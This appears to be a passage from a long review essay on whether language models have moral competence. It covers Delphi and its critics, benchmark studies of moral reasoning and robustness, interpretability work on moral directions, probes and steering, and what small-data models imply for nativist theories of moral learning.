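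When researchers gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that a group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property", it wrongly rejected 1.3% of them, including 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, so Delphi may have treated many of the original statements as claims about how the world is. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive.

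Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to training models to make ethical judgments at all, however accurate the models are. At best, they argue, such a system reproduces what one population thought at one time. An average of those opinions isn't a system of ethics, because people work out their ethics by arguing and by dissenting from what most others accept. A verdict such as "it's wrong" sets a norm for the person who receives it, even though Delphi's makers called the system a description of people's morality. Talat and colleagues also found that some of the judgments weren't moral ones. For example, drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is unwise but hardly unethical, and Delphi's verdict on it was "it's bad".

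In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues reply to such critics that they release the judgments as a record of what particular people thought, without endorsing them, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They accept that a system built on popular verdicts will inherit popular prejudices. Their remedy comes from Rawls, who came to think that ethics has to use both general principles and particular judgments, with the principles correcting the judgments. When they added ten moral rules to Delphi, the hybrid version did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones.

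Accepting this reply means accepting most of Talat and colleagues' objection, since the principles have to come from somewhere other than the average of people's judgments. But their objection doesn't count against Delphi's success at predicting those judgments.

### Better than most people at predicting people

Later general-purpose models predict some judgments very well without Delphi's special training. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A group of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, giving about 40 ratings per scenario. GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each scenario, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's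 ratings were. In a repeat with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The people were at a disadvantage, though, because nobody had asked them to guess the average rating. Suppose half rate singing in the park at 6 and half at 8. Someone who knows this but personally favours 8 is one point off the average, while a model that answers 7 is exactly right. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. That is probably true of belching in a lift, but a fairer comparison would ask people and models the same question.

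The models make odd errors. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while Americans rated it 7.7. It rated reading in church 2.7, while Americans rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of Bibles. All the models tended to misjudge the same cases, so the cause may be something they share, such as training text that includes only what people bother to write down.

These predictions are impressively accurate for the United States, though not necessarily elsewhere. The results also count against the idea that a learner needs a body and a social life to find out what a community approves of.

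### Why right answers may not be enough

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues argued that developers need evidence of moral competence (good answers given for the right reasons) as well as moral performance. For example, a hospital that wants help allocating organs can check a model's answers on a few hundred old cases. Correct answers give the hospital some reason to trust the model with a new patient if the model based them on the considerations that matter, but much less if it got them right because they resembled text it was trained on.

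May, one of the co-authors, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that models have been trained on nearly everything on the internet, including the standard moral tests and expert writing about the answers. A good answer may therefore be a facsimile of moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues want testers to write new cases that would catch a model copying. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. A model that merely associates tangled family relationships with incest might condemn what happened, even though nobody did anything incestuous.

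The right answer to a moral question can also depend on many details. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it's usually fine if you're planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details within a single case to see which ones change a model's answer. They also propose repeating each case in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

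The last problem they raise is that morality varies between cultures and between areas of life, and no clever test can deal with that. They suggest that writing tests for particular cultures might take an international effort. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but allows that future ones might be.

### Noticing what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that some test cases make language models look better at moral judgment than they are, because the cases already pick out the morally relevant facts. A case that begins "Tom steals medicine to save his wife", for example, uses the words "steals" and "save" to mark what matters and leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather. The researchers also compare a system that predicts people's moral verdicts to one that predicts people's answers in arithmetic, which would have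 to reproduce common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller.

Researchers tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model, and a group of ordinary people, had to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases from published collections, no model did significantly worse than the ordinary people at any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better than them at four.

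The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant details among irrelevant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant details. The other three models did about as well as people.

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, which seems a little strong. Claude had the largest drop. The researchers estimate that raters would prefer its list of relevant features to a person's about 53% of the time for the published cases and 41% for the new ones. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers used the best of several for each case but took each model's first. The raters scored professional philosophers no higher than anyone else. Either philosophers are no better at cases like these, or the raters couldn't recognise better moral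 reasoning, which would weaken the results for the models too. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old.

But the worry about tidy test cases extends beyond those models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. They judged that only one gave a model raw information from which it had to identify the moral issue itself. Fifty-two papers compared the model's verdicts with reference answers. Only 28 checked whether the model was consistent, and only three checked whether it could tell when it needed more information. Thirty-three asked for justifications, but none examined whether the model's stated justification had actually led to its verdict.

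Snoswell and colleagues would also drop the reference answers in most cases, because reasonable people disagree about hard moral questions. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives good reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are ones a sensible person might make. We can't learn much about any of these from Delphi's 92.8%.

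### Scoring the reasoning

Another way to deal with the lack of agreed answers is to grade the model's reasoning. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might require the response to mention a certain affected group, or to explain how one consideration bears on another. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. A separate language model decides which criteria a response meets.

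The researchers applied this to the thinking that models write out before they reply. On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logically integrating conflicting considerations. Scores on the latter ranged from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for Qwen3-235B. Skill at mathematics or programming did not predict a model's score, and in several model families a smaller model scored higher than the largest one.

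Some of this may be an effect of the method. A smaller model may need to spell out steps that a larger one can skip, and each step is another chance to meet a criterion. For most of the commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the thinking, which may omit steps. The scoring is also strict. Experts who tried to write high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

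Zhu and Lazar suspected that the contest was unfair in another way. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer should consider, while the models had simply answered. So they asked models to write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists these covered. (Lazar also worked on the two more sceptical papers about tidy test cases.)

| Model | Share of the philosophers' criteria met by the model's ordinary answer | Share covered by the model's own list |
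|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' lists also contained many considerations that the philosophers had missed. 44% of the philosophers' own criteria broke the benchmark's rules by being too specific, and rewriting them raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the benchmark suggested.

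Zhu and Lazar are surely right that the low scores were partly an artefact, but the bottom half of the table makes the high scores look less impressive. The list from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covers more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro's does, though its ordinary answers are far worse. Listing what might matter in a dilemma therefore seems to be the easy part, at least for a model trained on so much text, unless the grading model graded too generously. They accept that writing such a list and building a sound argument are different tasks. The large models do better than the small ones when they have to write an answer.

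### Means, omissions and exceptions

If models have learned morality in some depth, they should also draw the finer distinctions that nativists emphasize. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary of the literature, describes a test by Fränken and colleagues, who used diagrams of cause and effect to generate many new dilemmas. GPT-4 and Claude 2, both models from 2023, rated harm used as a means as less permissible than harm as a side effect, as people do. They also distinguished harm that would have happened anyway from harm that someone could have avoided. Because the dilemmas were new, the models can't simply have remembered the verdicts on them, though their training data certainly included many discussions of trolley problems.

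People make this distinction only weakly, and models tend to exaggerate such distinctions. Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On a measure of how strongly one feature of a case sways the choice, people scored around 0.6 and GPT-4 scored above 0.9. GPT-4 shared the human preference but applied it almost as a rule.

The same may be true of acting and failing to act. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which found that language models amplify human biases in moral decisions, including the preference for doing nothing. An adviser that exaggerates this preference would too often tell people to leave things as they are.

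Early language models had a lot of trouble recognizing justified exceptions to rules. Someone who understands why a pool forbids running will see that a lifeguard may run to a drowning child. In 2022 Jin and colleagues tested models on whether it was acceptable to break a rule in unusual circumstances. They found that the models relied heavily on the literal rule and on particular words, with a correlation of 0.90 for certain keywords. A year later, a system built by Kwon and colleagues scored 84 out of 100 on the same test, 20 points better than any earlier system. It combined GPT-4 with features taken from theories of moral psychology, so some of the improvement came from the theories.

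Delphi did rather well here for an older model. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which extra details changed a simple case, as with the bear. Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount.

Later models can still be inflexible. When Yuan and colleagues gave 20 of them dilemmas between two defensible options, the models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time. MINT Research reports that such preferences barely changed when the researchers spelled out bad consequences. Yet even the best models gave the same answer only 60 to 80% of the time when the same dilemma came in a different form.

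### The same case in other words

That inconsistency is the strongest evidence against moral competence, and it persists in better models. Oh and Demberg (2025) examined it in moral dilemmas in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. The most demanding test so far, in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026), put nine leading models in charge of simulated jobs.

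In one story, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions say to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to step in, and waiting will probably let the chemical spread. The researchers wrote five wordings of this story, each at five levels of seriousness, from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination 100 times. Their other two stories were about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about a bank's use of personal data.

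The study judged models on four requirements rather than on which option they chose. A model's choice had to stay the same when the story was paraphrased, and change at most once as the stakes rose. The model also had to avoid choosing at random or picking an option that everyone involved had rejected. No model met all four requirements in all three jobs, and doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. In the worst case, rewording the story changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points.

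The researchers conclude that such agents are not yet something developers can meaningfully align with human values. Three stories are too little evidence for that conclusion, and 99 points was the largest shift they found, not a typical one. They also measured these shifts in versions of the stories where either choice was defensible. In such cases a small influence can change a model's choice, and a model that answers inconsistently about the leak might still be consistent about the diary.

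Irrelevant details can change models' judgments even in easy cases. Zhu and Lazar, who are optimistic overall, cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments of fairly clear cases by more than 30%. Presentation affects people's judgments too, but if a paraphrase had reversed the judgments of nearly all the visitors to Hauser and colleagues' trolley website, the psychologists would have assumed that they had accidentally changed the question.

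## How language models represent moral concepts internally

Even if a model gives the same verdict when a case is reworded, that doesn't show that it has the moral concept. A model that labels reading a friend's diary as wrong might be responding to the breach of privacy or only to words that usually accompany disapproval. Its answer will be the same whenever the breach and those words appear together.

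Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, describe what they call the vocabulary-trap hypothesis, which is that incidental wording might change a model's verdict by activating parts of the network associated with some topic, even though the morally relevant facts stay the same. They recorded which neurons were most active as one model answered 54 moral prompts. In the trolley cases, some of these neurons were related to the mechanism for diverting the trolley. But recording activity can't show whether those neurons influenced the verdict. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the verdict changes.

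Researchers can study a model's internal representations only if they have access to its network, which mostly limits them to models that developers have published. The models in the 2026 studies have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and most are smaller and older than the leading commercial models.

### Directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into words and parts of words and computes a list of numbers for each. Every layer of the network revises the list, and the model makes its prediction from the last version. Researchers call the list at any stage the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, it contains 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything with a name, so researchers look for patterns across many of them, which they describe as directions.

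Suppose a model's hidden state had only three numbers. A researcher runs some sentences about cruelty through the model, and their average hidden state is (4, 3, 1). Similar sentences without cruelty average (1, 3, 5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0, −4), which has length √(3² + 0² + (−4)²) = 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction for cruelty, (0.6, 0, −0.8).

To score a new sentence, the researcher multiplies each number in its hidden state by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. If the direction is (0.6, 0, −0.8), a hidden state of (6, 2, 1) scores 3.6 + 0 − 0.8 = 2.8, and one of (2, 5, 4) scores 1.2 + 0 − 3.2 = −2. The sentence that scores 2.8 is more like the ones about cruelty.

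A linear probe finds a direction by training. Researchers run labelled sentences through the model and record the hidden states. They then train a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the sentence "cruel" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights, which together form the direction, until the classifier makes few mistakes. The researchers also check it on sentences that weren't used in training.

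The cosine measures how similar two directions are. If both have length 1, the cosine is the same multiply-and-add sum. For example, if the direction for unfairness were (0, 0.8, −0.6), its cosine with the direction for cruelty would be 0.48. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains some information, but the model might never use it. Steering tests whether the information can make a difference. While the model is processing a text, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its hidden state:

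new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

At a strength of 5, the hidden state (2, 5, 4) becomes (5, 5, 0), and its cruelty score rises from −2 to 3. If the model's verdict on an act then changes from acceptable to wrong, the direction can influence its verdicts. Researchers can also remove the direction to see how the model behaves without it.

### Early right–wrong directions

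*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) found a direction of this kind in BERT, an early language model. The researchers put verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and represented each question as an embedding, a single list of numbers. The direction along which these embeddings varied most accounted for about 26% of the variation and ran roughly from things people should do to things they shouldn't, with "kill people" at the far end. Scores along it correlated with people's moral opinions. The method also worked for phrases, where context can matter a great deal, as in "killing time", which is harmless. The researchers did not take this to show that BERT understands morality.

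Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) did something similar for pleasantness in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*. They used a single direction in an OpenAI embedding model to predict which of two scenarios is more pleasant, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles or one that hurts your gums. The predictions were correct 73.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a version of BERT fine-tuned on the ETHICS data.

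These results suggest that models learn a rough distinction between good and bad from text alone. But soft bristles can be good without being morally good, so a single good–bad direction falls far short of representing the concept "wrong".

### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested whether models also distinguish one moral concern from another. It examined seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and a fine-tuned version of each. The researchers calculated a direction for each of the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (which the study calls sanctity). For each concern, they averaged a model's hidden states over about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They then subtracted the average for scenes in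 which someone merely breaks a social convention.

They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven pretrained models, the labelled posts tended to score higher than the comparison posts for each of the five concerns, so the pattern must arise before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the pattern in different ways, such as making care stand out more in one Llama model and making all five concerns stand out less in one Qwen model.

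The separation was fairly weak, even at the layer that separated the posts best. In a typical pretrained model, a post about authority outscored a comparison post roughly 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also looked for smaller components with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. If a toy dictionary contained the features (0.6, 0, −0.8) and (0, 1, 0), the autoencoder could write the hidden state (3, 2, −4) as 5 times the first plus 2 times the second, with every other feature at zero. The autoencoder for one of the Llama models has a dictionary of about 131,000 features and uses 64 at a time. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly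 and look for what they have in common.

For each concern, the study selected the ten features in each sampled layer with the highest cosine similarity to the concern's direction. GPT-5.1 proposed labels for these features, and human experts checked the labels. Some features were very specific. In one Llama model, different care features responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. Other features were only loosely related to morality. One "authority" feature responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and a "fairness" feature responded to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies.

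Steering worked better than the Reddit scores might suggest. The researchers added each direction while a model answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the strength of steering. In four models, they also tried steering with the ten features instead, which usually had a larger effect. Steering along the main directions lowered general-knowledge scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

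However, the researchers used whichever layer gave the best response, and they mainly scored each direction on questions about its own concern. A direction that made a model rate everything as more important would also have passed. A better test was steering models away from authority and towards care. If the directions are labelled correctly, this should make models value benevolence more and tradition and conformity less. The answers moved as predicted in 76% of 84 comparisons. But these tests all used questionnaires, and a model that gives more caring answers to a questionnaire might not behave differently elsewhere.

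The study concludes that its results favour theories on which morality has several distinct parts over theories that reduce it to harm. That seems right, but the parts don't quite match the theory's five. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness and care together as concerns about protecting individuals.

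### Related but distinct directions

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how such directions relate to one another. If a model had only a general detector of moral content, its directions for different moral concerns should be nearly identical, with cosine similarities close to 1. If it treated the concerns as unrelated topics, the similarities should be close to 0.

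The study used three models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family and added a sixth concern, liberty. For each concern, it used 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a similar neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. The probes were almost always right, but each test had 16 sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

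In the main model, the cosines between the six directions averaged about 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions were distinct but partly aligned. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes the same way for six non-moral properties, including tense, grammaticality and positive or negative sentiment. The cosines between these probes averaged 0.013, so the training method alone doesn't make probes similar.

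The moral directions might still share emotional charge rather than moral content. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts, and the study didn't include a matched set of sentences that were upsetting but not about morality, such as descriptions of a wildfire.

The pattern formed early in pretraining. At the start, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes were no better than chance. By step 5,000, the cosine had risen to 0.34 and the probes were 97% accurate. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the model seems to have first learned what the concerns have in common and then separated them a little further.

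The study found no evidence that the concerns fall into the two groups the theory predicts, one protecting individuals and the other binding groups together. But the test was too weak to rule this out, because there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, and even a perfect match would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance. Still, in the main model, the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of the ten. The 14-model study didn't find the predicted groups either, but its results differed on purity, which usually stood apart from the other concerns. In this study, the most common pairing was care with purity.

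The directions also seem to depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated them for the largest dense model, OLMo-2 7B, from 30 scenes written by psychologists. The old and new directions for the same concern had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different concerns within the original set, calculated the same way, had an average cosine of 0.41 at one representative layer. The new estimates are noisy because there were only five scenes per concern, but the comparison is still a reason not to read much into the exact angles.

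A final experiment used dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two concerns accounted for about 12% of the direction for the dilemma, compared with 4% for unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest may represent the conflict itself. The rest could also reflect writing style, since the dilemmas read more like stories than the original sentences do, and the study's own analysis points to such differences.

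### Moral content or the word "morally"?

All these methods find parts of a model that behave differently when the text is moral, but those parts could be responding to something else that moral text tends to contain. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) distinguishes three things a component may respond to: moral content, any judgment based on a norm, or a cue word such as "morally".

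The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve norms that aren't moral. For example, someone inspects a tent before a camping trip or forgets to, or greets the host of a party or avoids them. A third kind concerns good and bad things that involve no conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They showed these to 14 models, with and without the word "morally" at the end of the prompt.

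The main experiment tested attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran the model on the worse version of a pair, such as the one about mocking, but replaced one head's output with its output from the better version. They then measured how far the model's answer moved towards approval. Repeating this for every head shows which ones affect the answer most.

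In each model, ten heads had been picked because they seemed specific to morality on an earlier set of moral pairs. On the new pairs, these heads were just as important for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads weakened the model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

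The heads may not be specific to norms. Without the cue word, they mattered just as much for pairs such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is being judged. They seem to help the model tell good from bad in anything that involves people.

The sparse autoencoder features did worse. Those that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". Ending a phrase about a harvest with "is morally" activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as a real moral pair did, and moral pairs without the word barely activated them. The autoencoders also captured little of what changed between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed better features. The 14-model study found its features by comparing moral scenes with breaches of convention in the same format, so those features don't have exactly this problem.

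But Liga and colleagues' results make steering harder to interpret. They calculated one direction from moral pairs and another from pairs about other norms, and the cosine similarities between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the direction from the other norms made the model's judgments of everything more favorable, including the harvests. So if steering along a supposedly moral direction changes a model's moral answers, researchers also need to check that its other answers stay the same.

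The models represent which matters are moral. When asked what each phrase was a matter of, they picked the annotators' category out of five 81 to 92% of the time. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers also found a direction in the activations that carried this information when the prompt didn't ask for it. Removing or swapping that direction weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

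The experiments used short English phrases and mostly measured how likely the models were to continue with words such as "good" or "wrong". When the models had to choose between two options instead, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

### Telling a concept from a vocabulary detector

If a language model has a moral concept, something inside it should respond to whether a text raises a moral issue, whatever words the text uses, and interfering with that part should mainly affect the model's moral verdicts. A detector of moral vocabulary would respond to an article about the origin of the word "theft", in which nobody does anything wrong. It would miss a plainly told story about a boy who takes a notebook from under his sister's mattress and reads it aloud to his friends. It would also be poor at distinguishing two sentences with almost the same words when only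 one raises a moral issue.

The features that responded to "morally" clearly fail, but the information about which matters are moral does much better. Liga and colleagues tested this information on 23 sets of "twins", in which the same careless act endangers either someone else or only the person doing it. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the original pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. It may have relied partly on whether another person was involved, but it must have learned more than that, because greeting a host also involves another person and was labelled as etiquette in the original pairs.

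This is good evidence that the models represent something more abstract than moral vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that they use this representation to reach their verdicts, since removing it changed the verdicts by only a few per cent. Most of the processing that the researchers could trace seems to happen in components that handle good and bad in general.

That doesn't necessarily count against moral competence. A person could judge both theft and bad manners with the same general sense of good and bad, and still judge theft for the right reasons, as long as it seemed bad because the owner lost something and hadn't consented. The heads draw on the words that differ between the two versions of a pair, but Liga and colleagues can't yet say exactly what the heads compute. In the pair about the crying child, the word "mocking" already expresses disapproval, so the model might be reacting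 to the word or to what happens to the child. Researchers could test this by replacing "mocking" with a neutral description, such as repeating the child's sobs back to her in a silly voice, and checking whether the same heads still lead the model to condemn the act.

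## What language models show about innate morality

Nativists argue that children couldn't learn adult moral distinctions from a few scoldings without inborn help. Language models now draw many of those distinctions, though nobody built a moral faculty into them. This might suggest that children don't need one either.

### The argument from existence

Philosophers first made this argument about grammar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the models an "empiricist existence proof" that statistical learners can learn rules of syntax without innate grammar. A similar argument could be made about morality.

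1. Before training, a language model has no knowledge, rules or learning mechanisms specific to morality.
2. After training, it draws the moral distinctions that people draw, including in new cases.
3. So a general learner can acquire these distinctions from experience.
4. So children don't need innate moral structure to acquire them.

The first premise is safer for morality than for grammar. In *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabe Dupre points out that engineers designed the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to process language. Its attention mechanism links words that are far apart in a sentence, so the design may contain something like a bias towards grammar, but nobody designed it with moral concepts such as cruelty or fairness in mind.

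The second premise is roughly true of the best models, though rewording a case can still change their verdicts. The inference from 3 to 4 is much weaker, because a model's experience is so unlike a child's.

### How much more a model reads

Dupre cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by age five. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would get roughly 15 trillion English words, between 430,000 and 1.5 million times what the five-year-old has heard.

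Most of this text isn't about morality, but neither is most of what children hear. If only one word in a thousand came from a passage about right and wrong, the model would still train on 15 billion words of such passages, over 400 times as many as the five-year-old has heard on all subjects.

*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) says that people acquire language despite poor input, while language models acquire it because their input is rich. A nativist about morality can likewise accept that a general learner could pick up moral distinctions from trillions of words, but deny that a child could do so from 35 million.

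Empiricists can reply that children get far more than words. They see when someone is hurt, know who is speaking and get scolded themselves. This extra information probably helps, though Dupre warns that it also gives a learner more hypotheses to choose between. Empiricists can reply more directly by training models on less text.

### Models with a child's share of words

Researchers have done this for grammar. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited teams to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The main test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

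*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews this work and puts the best scores at 81% for 10 million words and 86% for 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

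The nativist argument rests on a few constructions that children master with hardly any direct evidence. For example, children learn to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" They rarely hear a sentence that rules out simply moving the first "is" to the front, yet they don't make that mistake. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words after removing sentences that directly demonstrate the correct rules. Their transformers scored above chance on all four constructions tested, but only 54% on questions like this one, even with 50 million words. Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference.

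Yang and colleagues conclude that these rules could be acquired without innate syntax, but that children learn more efficiently than the models. They tried building biases into the networks, including two specific to language, but none reliably closed the gap. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty argument nor show that children need innate grammar. They add that most of the models went through their text several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

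In morality, as in language, a lack of direct evidence for a distinction doesn't show that a general learner can't find it. Children may seldom hear anyone compare doing harm with allowing it, but they hear plenty about causes, blame and excuses, which may be enough to learn the distinction. Empiricists should also be cautious, because a model's good average score can hide failures on the disputed cases.

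The grammar scores don't carry over to moral judgement. Grammar is a pattern in the words, so a text contains examples of it, but a moral verdict depends on what happened and why, which small models are very bad at working out. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded from young children's point of view in 20 families. One model trained on all the families' data, about 2.8 million tokens, scored 67% on grammar but 50%, the same as guessing, on a test of everyday physical and social knowledge. More text helps only a little. In the third BabyLM challenge, models trained on up to 100 million words stayed close to chance on a test of this kind. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on that much text fell well short of children at recognising breaches of the norms of conversation.

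### Learning from people who may have the faculty

If nativists are right, the people who wrote the training text were born with a moral faculty, and a model might be copying what that faculty produces without having the faculty itself. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) similarly interprets the evidence as mostly showing pattern matching and imitation. It cites a study by Simmons in which models gave moral justifications suited to whatever political identity the prompt suggested. But a good novelist can do that too, so this ability doesn't show that a model lacks moral concepts.

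Empiricists also have a good answer to the worry about copying. Children learn from the same sort of people. When a father scolds his daughter for pushing a boy but not for standing by, she hears what his moral faculty produces, if he has one. Nativists say that she couldn't learn the distinction from his verdicts without a moral faculty of her own. If a model could learn it from the same verdicts, the nativists would be wrong.

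However, large models are trained on much more than moral verdicts. Law textbooks define battery, philosophers state the principle of double effect, and many web pages explain the trolley problem. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* says earlier research suggests that statistical learning can produce moral abstractions "without explicit moral supervision". That is true in that nobody has to label the examples, but the text contains much moral instruction that no five-year-old receives.

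The copying objection also reveals a gap in the existence argument. Showing that a model can learn a distinction from people who already draw it doesn't explain how people first came to draw it. Empiricists need a separate explanation for that, such as Prinz's appeal to problems that all societies face.

### The same verdicts by another route

A language model might reach the same moral verdicts as people in a different way, just as a camera forms images without a retina. Dupre makes this point about grammar. The poverty argument concerns what people know, so a model that produces the right sentences answers the argument only if it has learned the rules that people use. Dupre doubts that models learn these rules, because they learn compact patterns in text, and text reflects grammar mixed with speakers' beliefs, intentions and much else. Moral writing also reflects more than moral judgment,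 since people sometimes condemn things to impress their friends or win lawsuits.

Some evidence suggests that models and people differ. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and found that the models' agreement with people varied across experiments. If the models had learned the rules people use, they should have agreed with people more consistently, but this evidence comes from models that are now old.

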